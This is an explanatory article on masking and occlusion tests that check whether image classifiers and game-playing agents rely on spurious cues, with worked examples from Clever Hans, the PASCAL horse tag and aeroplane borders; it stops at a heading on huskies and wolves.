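# Masking inputs to test whether classifiers and game agents rely on spurious cues

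## What a masking test is

In a masking test, an experimenter hides part of the input to a trained machine-learning model, for instance by painting a grey square over one corner of a photograph. The experimenter then runs the model again and compares the two results. A large change suggests that the model was using something in the hidden part. Researchers also call this procedure occlusion. The content that replaces the hidden part is called the fill, and it can be grey, black, a blur, random noise or invented background.

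Such a test is useful mainly because a model can reach right answers by relying on spurious cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes an image model that seems to recognise cows well but fails when they are not on grassland. The model had relied heavily on the grass, and ordinary testing had not revealed this.

### Classifiers and agents

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its answer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a typical classifier, a network that took a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph and returned 1,000 probabilities, one for each kind of object. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the correct label.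 This procedure doesn't specify which part of a photograph should matter.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard account, in which a reinforcement learning agent and its environment interact in a loop. The environment sends the agent an observation, which in a video game is the current screen. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into an action, such as moving a paddle up. The environment then sends the next observation, and a reward function assigns a number to each step, such as the points just scored. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of the total reward, R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … up to the end of the game, where s is the situation at each step and a is the action.

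An agent's action changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. One bad move under a mask can harm the rest of the game, so it makes sense to compare scores over whole games.

### Why a good test score is not enough

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Grass, for example, is a spurious cue for recognizing cows. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to tell hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the X-ray. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, this alone gave fairly good predictions. In the Atari game Pong, the built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height roughly indicates the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and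 colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, recount how agents trained on Pong came to rely on the opponent's paddle, and how their performance dropped when experimenters hid the opponent.

A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious cue in the data and fails when the cue is missing or misleading. A dataset can contain many spurious cues that a given model never uses, so finding out whether the model relies on them requires experimenting on the model as well as inspecting the data.

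Developers normally check a model on a test set, a share of the data that they picked at random and kept out of training. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut. A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The test pictures followed the same pattern, so any of these rules would work on them, and the network scored well. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

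More test data from the same source would not have helped, because two rules that give the same answer on every picture from that source get the same score on any sample of it. In real datasets the cue is rarely perfect, so a model that relies on it loses a few points on the examples without the cue. But a model that uses the intended rule also makes some mistakes, so the total score does not distinguish the two models.

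Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation data, which developers use to choose between candidate models, often carry the same spurious correlations as the training and test data. Accuracy then stays high until deployment, when it can fall sharply. Research on game agents has had even less protection against spurious correlations because, as Blüml and colleagues note, agents in the traditional benchmarks are trained and evaluated in the identical game.

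### Clever Hans

The model for all these experiments is a test on a horse. In the early 1900s, a Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission of experts looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then kept the answer from the person asking the question, as he describes in *Clever Hans*.

Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them, held so that nobody present could see the number, and alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew it. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers,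 he got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on Hans being tired that day or upset by strange conditions. In all the public performances, the questioner had known the answer, as in training, so the performances were in effect a test set from the same source as the training.

Pfungst then masked Hans's view with large blinders to test whether the horse was picking up cues by sight. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures. An earlier, smaller pair had given unclear results because Hans kept straining to see past the edge. In more than a third of those trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he was right in 72% of these uncertain cases. Counting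 them as "blindfolded" would suggest that Hans needed no visual signals, and several observers had made this mistake.

Hans was watching the questioner's posture. The questioner bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps. Hans responded the same way in twenty-six trials of this sort.

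In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) retell the episode as an early test by intervention. They argue that a correct answer doesn't show how the horse, or the classifier, arrived at it.

### Removal, cue-only and insertion tests

Pfungst's experiments already contain the three designs that later work on models has used.

In a removal test, the experimenter hides the suspected cue, as the blinders did, and checks whether performance falls. If it falls, the hidden region probably mattered. If it holds steady, the model may be ignoring the cue, or it may have a second cue that works as well.

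In a cue-only test, the experimenter shows only the suspected cue, or hides whatever the task requires, and checks whether performance stays high. Pfungst found that Hans tapped just as correctly when the questioner didn't speak the question, as long as the questioner had a number in mind and stood in view. Hans could not have been doing arithmetic in those trials, because he was never given the sum. A good score shows that the cue is sufficient, but the model might still make some use of the proper evidence when both are present.

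In an insertion test, the experimenter adds the cue to an input where it does not belong and checks whether the output changes. The 14 taps for 3 plus 4 are an example. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) combined removal with insertion on a classifier that recognised horses by a tag in the corner of the photograph. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse".

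A removal test also needs a control mask of the same size and fill over an irrelevant region, because a grey square can lower performance even when it hides nothing relevant. Pfungst controlled for the effect of the blinders themselves by leaving them on in both conditions.

### The basic measure

Write f(x) for the probability that a classifier gives to some class when the input is x, and x′ for the same input with one region replaced by the fill. The effect of the region is

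f(x) − f(x′),

the output on the original minus the output on the masked copy. A positive value means that the region had been supporting the class, and a value near zero that hiding it made little difference. The value can also be negative, when the hidden part had been counting against the class. For a whole test set the same subtraction applies to accuracy, and for an agent to its average score per game.

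In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 related methods for explaining models all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the results for each feature. Plain occlusion makes the simplest choices. It overwrites one region with a fixed value, records the prediction, and moves to the next region. The underlying logic is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. Masking only approximates this, because covering a tag with a grey square also adds the square to the image.

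In an invented example, a classifier sorts photographs into foxes and dogs, and many of the fox photographs carry an agency's tag in the lower left corner. The experimenter runs the classifier on a test set of ten photographs, first unaltered, then with a grey square over the lower left corner, then with the same square over the upper right corner as a control.

| Photographs | Right, nothing hidden | Right, tag's corner hidden | Right, opposite corner hidden |
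|---|---|---|---|
| 4 foxes with a tag | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 fox without a tag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 dogs without a tag | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All 10 | 9 (90%) | 6 (60%) | 9 (90%) |

Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points when the tag's corner is hidden and stays the same when the opposite corner is hidden, so the loss comes from covering that particular corner rather than from adding a grey square. All the new errors are on tagged foxes, and the one untagged fox was already misclassified before masking. The classifier still labels one tagged fox correctly with its tag hidden, so it may have learned something about foxes as well. For a single photograph, the probability of "fox" might be 0.92 on the original, 0.31 with the tag hidden and 0.90 with the other corner hidden, which gives effects of 0.61 and 0.02.

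Ten photographs are too few to generalise from. If masking were as likely to repair an answer as to spoil one, three changed answers would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time. With six changed answers, that figure drops to about 3%. An easy next step would be an insertion test, which involves pasting the tag onto the five dogs and counting how many the classifier then labels as foxes.

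### Occlusion maps

The example assumes that somebody already suspects the tag. If nobody suspects a particular cue, the experimenter can mask each region in turn. Zeiler and Fergus did this to find out whether their network was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They covered one part of the picture with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated this until they had covered every part. Plotting these probabilities by the square's position gives an occlusion map, with low values where covering the picture made the correct class less probable. An occlusion map is one kind of saliency map, a picture that marks which parts of an input most affect a model's output.

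One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped steeply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest internal feature they examined responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel. So part of a picture can strongly activate the network without determining its answer. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model does localise objects. They printed maps for three photographs, which are enough to demonstrate the method but too few to show how often the network relies on the background instead.

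Sliding a masking square across a picture is simple but fairly slow, because the model has to run once for each position. A 32-pixel square moved 16 pixels at a time across a 224 × 224-pixel picture has 13 × 13 = 169 positions. If the square is too small, it can leave enough of a cue showing for the model to keep using it.

### Masking a finished model and training on masked data

The tests described so far change only the input to a trained model. A different experiment masks the training data and trains a new model on what remains. Researchers describe both as removing a feature, and Covert and colleagues list training separate models among the removal techniques, but the two can give very different results.

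Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a standard network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. When they replaced 90% of the pixels in each photograph, chosen at random, with a constant value, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

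Masking a finished model's inputs is the way to learn what that model depends on, although some of the drop in its score may come from how unusual the masked inputs are. Training on masked data removes most of that strangeness but produces a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The new model's score measures the information left in the data. If a classifier trained without the fox tags does as well as the old one, the old one may still have relied on the tags because they were in its training data.

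Training on the cue alone is a good way to audit a dataset. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, did this with five collections of clinical speech recordings. They used software to extract and join the stretches in which nobody was speaking, then trained classifiers on the near-silence. With one common way of encoding the sound, the classifier for dysarthria (slurred speech from poor muscle control) scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on the full recordings, where 1 is perfect. For depression, both scores were 0.74. In the two Parkinson's collections, scores were lower on silence, at 0.46 against 0.74 in one and 0.65 against 0.75 in the other. The fifth collection contains only people who stutter, so the classifier was trained to identify where each recording was made. It scored 0.89 on silence and 0.85 on the full recordings.

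These figures deserve some caution because the dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing, and in the depression data a program that always answered "not depressed" would score roughly 0.66. The "silent" parts may also contain breathing between words, which could be a real symptom. Still, the recording-site result leaves little doubt that background sound in that collection carries information about the circumstances of recording. A classifier could exploit such information wherever patients and healthy speakers were recorded under different circumstances. To find out whether a particular diagnostic model does so, one would have to mask its input after it has been trained on full recordings.

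## What removing a feature can prove in theory

A trained classifier cannot run on part of an input. A network built for 224-by-224-pixel photographs needs a number for every pixel, so an experimenter who removes a copyright tag has to fill those pixels with other values. The model's output "without the tag" is undefined until the experimenter chooses these values, and different choices can give very different results for the same model and photograph.

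### Three definitions of absence

Covert and colleagues set out what a replacement has to achieve. Split the input x into a visible part, x_V, and a hidden part, x_H. Removing x_H means building a new function F(x_V) from the model f. With nothing hidden, F must give the same output as f. With something hidden, F must not change when the hidden values change, because otherwise information about them is still getting through. Blurring fails this second condition, since a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain. Three common rules satisfy both:

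- A fixed value: F(x_V) = f(x_V, r), where r is a constant such as grey.
- A draw from other examples: F(x_V) = E[f(x_V, X_H)]. The experimenter copies the hidden part from a randomly chosen example, runs the model, and averages the output over many draws.
- A conditional draw: F(x_V) = E[f(X) | X_V = x_V]. The draws now come only from examples whose visible part matches the one in front of the model.

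The measured effect of a feature can depend heavily on what replaces it. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs, 50 of which show horses. Forty of the horse photographs carry a tag, and no other photograph does. A classifier outputs 1 if there is a tag and 0 if there isn't. If the tag in one photograph is replaced with a fixed blank fill, the output drops from 1 to 0. With draws from the whole collection, it drops to 0.4 on average, because 40 of the 100 photographs have a tag. With conditional draws, which come only from horse photographs, it drops to 0.8 on average, because 40 of those 50 have one. The measured effect of the tag is therefore 1, 0.6 or 0.2, even though the classifier's output depends only on the tag.

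Covert and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for the conditional draw. If f(x) estimates the probability of a label given the whole input, then by the laws of probability, the estimate given only part of the input is the average of f over the hidden values that are likely given the visible ones. Draws from the whole collection give the same average if the hidden and visible parts are independent, but tags and horses are not independent. Using a fixed value assumes an imaginary dataset in which the hidden part always has that value.

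The conditional draw can credit features that the model never uses. If the tag-reading classifier is shown only the horse, conditional draws give an output of 0.8, compared with an average of 0.4 when nothing is visible. The output doubles because horses predict tags, even though the classifier doesn't use the horse. The conditional draw therefore suits questions about what information the data contain. The other two rules are more direct for finding out whether the model itself relies on a shortcut, although they can create pictures unlike any in the training data. The conditional draw is also hard to compute for images, and practical fills only approximate it.

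### Necessity and sufficiency

Removal tests and cue-only tests answer different questions. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines the difference in terms of F. A set of features S is sufficient for a prediction if showing S alone keeps the output within a small tolerance ε of the original:

|F(x_S) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

It is necessary if hiding S brings the output within ε of F(∅), the average output when nothing is visible:

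|F(x_rest) − F(∅)| ≤ ε.

This standard for necessity is strict, because a cue that merely lowers the output doesn't meet it. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a looser test that changes only the feature in question and counts how often the model's answer flips. Its test of sufficiency holds the feature fixed, varies everything else, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

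Three classifiers are given a photograph of a tagged horse. The first outputs 1 ("horse") if it detects a tag or a horse, the second only if it detects both, and the third if it detects a horse, with or without a tag. The masked region is filled with a blank background, in which none of them detects a tag or a horse.

| Visible | Tag or horse | Tag and horse | Horse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and horse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
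| Horse (tag hidden) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tag (horse hidden) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "or" classifier relies on tags and the "horse only" classifier doesn't, but hiding the tag makes no difference to either, so a removal test on the tag cannot distinguish them. Hiding the horse can, because the "or" classifier still answers "horse". A removal test on the tag does show that the "and" classifier relies on it, but a cue-only test gives 0, which would wrongly suggest that it doesn't.

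Occlusion maps can miss redundant cues because they hide one region at a time. For the "or" classifier, the map would be flat if the square never covered both cues at once, even though hiding both changes the output from 1 to 0. Covert and colleagues note that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter together. Checking combinations soon takes a lot of computation. A photograph divided into 49 squares has 1,176 pairs to hide and about 563 trillion possible combinations.

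*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proposes searching for a small set that passes both tests by minimising a weighted sum of the sufficiency gap and the necessity gap, the two differences in the definitions. For the "or" classifier, the tag alone has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 1. For the "and" classifier, these gaps are 1 and 0. For either classifier, only the tag and horse together bring both gaps to 0.

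Necessity and sufficiency can also come in degrees. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance of the outcome given the factor, and the probability of necessity as the chance of the factor given the outcome. Suppose the experimenter covers the tag and the horse independently, each half the time. For the "or" classifier, the output is 1 in 100% of the trials with a visible tag, and the tag is visible in about 67% of the trials with output 1. For the "and" classifier, the figures are 50% and 100%. For the classifier that ignores tags, they are 50% and 50%, which is what chance would give. These percentages depend on how often the experimenter covers each part, so a study that reports them has to report that too.

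### Shapley values

Many researchers would prefer one score per feature to a collection of tests. The most popular choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members, and the earnings u(S) are the model's output when only the features in S are visible. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

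φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In practical terms, reveal the features one at a time in random order, record how much the output changes when feature i appears, and average over all possible orders.

A tag and a horse can be revealed in two orders. For the "or" classifier, revealing the tag first raises the output by 1 and revealing it second adds nothing, so the tag's average contribution is ½. For the "and" classifier, revealing the tag first adds nothing and revealing it second adds 1, so the average is again ½.

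| Classifier | Effect of hiding the tag | Effect of showing only the tag | Shapley value of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag or horse | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Tag and horse | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Horse only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of the available summaries. It detects the redundant tag that a removal test misses, and the values of all the features always add up to the total change in output. Watson and colleagues show that it amounts to a feature's average contribution to sufficiency, and they argue that reporting specific sufficient and necessary sets is more informative than averaging over all of them. The table supports their argument, because the "or" and "and" classifiers have identical Shapley values even though, on untagged horses, the "or" classifier would still work and the "and" classifier would fail every time. Anyone deciding whether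 to use the classifier on untagged photographs would need the separate tests.

Averaging also dilutes redundant cues. If any one of ten interchangeable cues is enough to trigger the answer, each gets a Shapley value of only 0.1. The scores depend on the replacement rule as well. For the crude tag-reading classifier in the collection of 100 photographs, drawing replacements from the whole collection gives the tag 0.6 and the horse 0, while conditional draws give the tag 0.4 and the horse 0.2.

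### Features that help without predicting anything

Hiding a feature can make a model less accurate even if the feature by itself is not associated with the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable when it helps the model by cancelling out noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model adjusts for age, and hiding a patient's age would make its predictions worse. Lighting or weather could play a similar role in photographs.

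Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. The label z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly. If z = −1 and η = 3, then x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so the model correctly outputs −1. Replacing x₂ with 0 changes the output to 2, which gives the wrong class.

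They then made the noise in the two features only partly correlated and derived exact scores for the best possible linear classifier. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas imply that setting the suppressor to zero raises the mean squared error by about 0.25, compared with 1.02 for the informative feature. Shuffling the suppressor's values among the examples, a form of drawing from other examples, raises it by about 0.51. The usual Shapley values also give the suppressor some credit, with either kind of draw. Considering only the top-ranked features wouldn't solve the problem, because in some cases the suppressor's weight in the model is more than twice that of the informative feature.

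When a cue-only test shows only x₂, the output can depend only on noise, so accuracy over a whole test set stays at chance. A cue that gives better-than-chance accuracy on its own must therefore be more than a suppressor. But chance accuracy does not prove that a cue is a suppressor, because the tag in the "and" classifier also does no better than chance on its own.

Whether it is a mistake to credit a suppressor depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be associated with the label, a definition they call tentative. If the question is only which inputs affect the model's output, x₂ counts, because editing it changes the output. But as Haufe and colleagues point out for a similar example, a real-world change to x₂ would also change x₁, and their effects on the output would cancel out. Masking changes only one input, so it tests the model's formula rather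 than what would happen if the patient were older. This matters when the masked feature is a protected attribute such as sex, because the model may be using it to remove that attribute's influence from other features, and masking it could restore that influence.

The mathematics covers a linear model with two features, and real suppressors are rarely completely independent of the label. Still, it shows that a removal test alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from a useful correction.

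### Attribution maps and what a model has learned

Attribution methods score each part of an input for its importance, and researchers often read the resulting maps as pictures of what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this reading in *Feature salience* (2026), using networks that told cats from dogs. They prepared three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in a fixed position. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

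The table gives the networks' average scores on all three kinds of test data. The score is the chance that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
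| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had clearly learned the shortcut, and those in the middle row had not. Clark and colleagues applied five popular attribution methods and found that the maps for these two groups barely differed around the watermark, though they should differ markedly if they show what a model has learned. When a watermark was present, its area received about twice the importance of an average part of the picture, regardless of the network's training data. Without a watermark, the same area received about the average. Across the three groups, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been paired with dogs in training or spread evenly explained only 2% or 3%.

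Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark even more importance than the other networks did. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues also reversed how brightness was stored, so that low numbers meant bright pixels. The pictures were the same and the networks performed about as well, but three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. One of the three did so only for networks trained on pictures with watermarks. A second experiment, with overall lightness as the cue for telling animals from vehicles, gave similar results for four of the five methods.

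A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the tag, because it may be highlighted only for being bright or having sharp edges. One of these five methods had drawn attention to a tag when Lapuschkin and colleagues investigated their horse classifier. Pasting that tag onto a car changed the classifier's answer, which is much better evidence of reliance than the highlighting.

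The study used one standard type of network and left the attribution methods at their default settings, so other combinations might do better. The five methods either use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, or pass scores backwards through the network. None of them covers a region and runs the model again, so the results aren't evidence against masking tests. The experimenters identified the shortcut by changing where the watermark appeared and measuring performance, which dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 in the networks that relied on it and didn't drop in those trained on evenly spread watermarks.

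### Many policies that fit one level

Redundancy is common in video games, where the background often moves in step with the action. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a formal model of the problem after finding that an agent playing *Sonic the Hedgehog* had come to rely on the on-screen timer and score. In slightly adapted notation, the agent's observation is

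o = h(c(s), g_θ(s)).

Here s is the game's underlying state, such as the positions of all the objects. The function c produces the part of the screen that works the same way in every level, including the player's character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces the part specific to level θ, such as the background, and h combines the two into one screen. Because the rules and rewards are the same in every level, if an agent does worse on a new level, the cause must be its use of the level-specific part. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting.

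A game with a single number for its state shows how it arises. Suppose the best action is always −s, which moves the character back to the centre. The screen displays x₁ = s in every level. It also displays a background value x₂, which equals s in level 1 and −s in level 2. Consider the policies

a = −[αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂],

where α is the share of the weight on the invariant part. In level 1, x₁ and x₂ are equal, so every value of α gives the perfect action. In level 2 the action is −(2α − 1)s. With α = 1 the agent still plays perfectly, with α = ½ it stands still, and with α = 0 it moves the wrong way. No score from level 1 could have revealed the difference.

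The linear example in the paper has the same structure with vectors in place of single numbers. The agent observes W_c s and W_θ s, where the matrix W_c is constant and W_θ is random for each level. Both matrices preserve all the information in s, which means that multiplying either by its own transpose (W_cᵀW_c or W_θᵀW_θ) gives the identity matrix. If the best action is Ps, the policy

K = [αPW_cᵀ, (1 − α)PW_θᵀ]

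produces αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps in its training level, whatever the value of α. In a different level, θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α)PW_θᵀW_θ′s, which is generally not the right action. Only α = 1 works everywhere.

Song and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent does not settle on α = 1 in a one-step version of the problem, where the agent has to cancel out a random starting state. Starting from weights of zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights, which spreads them over every signal that works. Their formulas imply that after training on m levels with unrelated backgrounds, m/(m + 1) of the weight is on the invariant part, which is half after one level and about 91% after ten.

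In a calculated example with a state of 10 numbers and a level-specific part of 1,000, a policy that does nothing has an average cost of 5, and the ideal policy has a cost of 0. Training on one level reduces the cost to 0 in that level but only to about 1.26 in new ones. Training on ten levels reduces the cost in new levels to about 0.05. Starting from random weights adds further error, because gradient descent never changes weights in directions that don't affect the cost in the training levels.

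In experiments on a version with many steps, Song and colleagues found that the gap between training levels and new levels grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the size of the level-specific part. Adding extra linear layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though these layers don't let it represent anything new. One important simplification is that the model keeps the two parts of the observation in fixed, separate places, whereas in a real game they overlap and move.

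Masking can reveal a reliance on level-specific features that can't be seen from the score in the training level. In the linear example, blanking out the level-specific part shrinks the action from Ps to αPs, so the strength of the remaining response gives α directly. This works because the contributions of the invariant and level-specific parts add up. A neural network could instead combine them as the "or" classifier does, in which case blanking the background would change nothing. The experimenter would then have to blank the invariant part, or alter the background so that it conflicts with the invariant part.

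## Case reports: image classifiers that read tags, watermarks and borders

A classifier labeled a picture of a car "horse" because of a tag in the image. It had learned this shortcut by accident from a public dataset that researchers had used for years. Later papers often cite this case. The original evidence consists of a heatmap, a few edited pictures and some comparisons across the test set, each of which supports a different conclusion.

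### The horse tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, such as boats, cats and horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a neural network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, describes the edges in many small patches, summarises these descriptions for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and adds up the resulting numbers with learned weights. Each part has its own weights, so the classifier can learn that a pattern matters only near the bottom of the picture.

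They scored both by average precision, which is 100 if a classifier ranks every horse photograph above all the others. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45 on horses and the network 81.60, so the horse scores gave no reason to prefer either. But the Fisher vector classifier scored only between 42 and 60 on the other animals, and 59.99 across all 20 classes, against the network's 72.12. In hindsight, this was a hint that its horse score was suspect, though not proof, because a class can be easier than others for legitimate reasons.

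The suspicion came from heatmaps (colour saliency maps) that Lapuschkin and colleagues made with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the model's output score, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole score is divided among the pixels. For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap was concentrated on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset, all from one horse-themed picture site.

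Clark and colleagues later showed that a heatmap can highlight a tag just because it has sharp edges, so the edited pictures are stronger evidence than the heatmaps. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. In the insertion test, the green meadow under the sports car can't explain the change in classification, even though a meadow might suggest horses, because it was there both with and without the tag.

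The network's steady output suggests that the editing hadn't damaged the image of the horse. These edits don't show whether the classifier needed this particular tag or would have responded to any small text in that corner. Pasting in a different line of text of the same size would show which.

A few edited pictures are enough to prove that the shortcut exists and can decide the answer, but not to show how often it does. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared recall, the share of horses that a classifier finds, on test photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher with the tag, and the network's was about the same either way. They plotted this result but gave no figures in the text. The comparison also uses different photographs, not two versions of the same one, and they don't report how many tagged horses the classifier would miss if someone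 removed every tag.

The tag can't account for the whole score, since four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. In many of those, the classifier's heatmaps highlighted hurdles and other scenery from riding competitions. Similarly, its heatmaps for boats highlighted the water and marked parts of the boats as evidence against "boat". The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

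### Grouping heatmaps

Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye for tags is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups so that a person only needs to look at a few from each group.

The method shrinks every heatmap to a coarse grid of 20 × 20 values and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The method then computes

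L = D − W

and finds its eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a solution v other than zero. If v has one constant value within each unconnected group, Lv is 0. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of groups with no links between them.

Four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs, for example, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Real groups are rarely quite separate, so the researchers looked for a few values near zero followed by a jump. (They used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

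For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs, this produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles. Grouping the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it covers very few pixels. A person still has to decide whether each group reflects a spurious cue or a sensible way of recognising the object.

It can be hard to tell whether a classifier relies on a cue such as the hurdles without changing the input. Both classifiers found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles. The hurdles may not be the reason in both cases, because those photographs also tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which is a distinctive pose. The network's heatmaps concentrated on the horse and the rider's knees, and Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. This is plausible,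 but it depends on the heatmaps being right, whereas masking the hurdles would have tested it directly.

### The borders around aeroplanes

Spectral relevance analysis also revealed a cue used by the neural network, which had looked like the sounder of the two models. The network needed square pictures, so its developers had shrunk each photograph and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue bands above and below the photograph. In one small group of aeroplane heatmaps, much of the score came from these bands. The researchers had missed this cue when they earlier inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

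To test the suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the strips in other ways and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the score. Random noise lowered it most, while plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping did and much less than plain bands of random colours. On photographs without aeroplanes, suitably coloured plain bands raised the score, while noise, cropping and mirrored image content lowered it. The effect was stronger in the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which have bands at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 upright ones, which have them at the sides. This fits the explanation that the network had learned to associate plain sky with aeroplanes.

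This evidence is stronger than the horse edits because it covers the whole test set and compares several fills, but the measure is weaker because we can't tell from a lower average score how many answers changed. Other measurements suggested that the network recognised aeroplanes mostly by the aircraft themselves, so the bands seem to have contributed to its answers without usually determining them.

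This cue came from the software that prepared the photographs, so nobody could have found it by looking through the originals. Plain blue would also be a bad fill for a masking test on this network, because it counts as evidence for "aeroplane".

### Huskies and wolves

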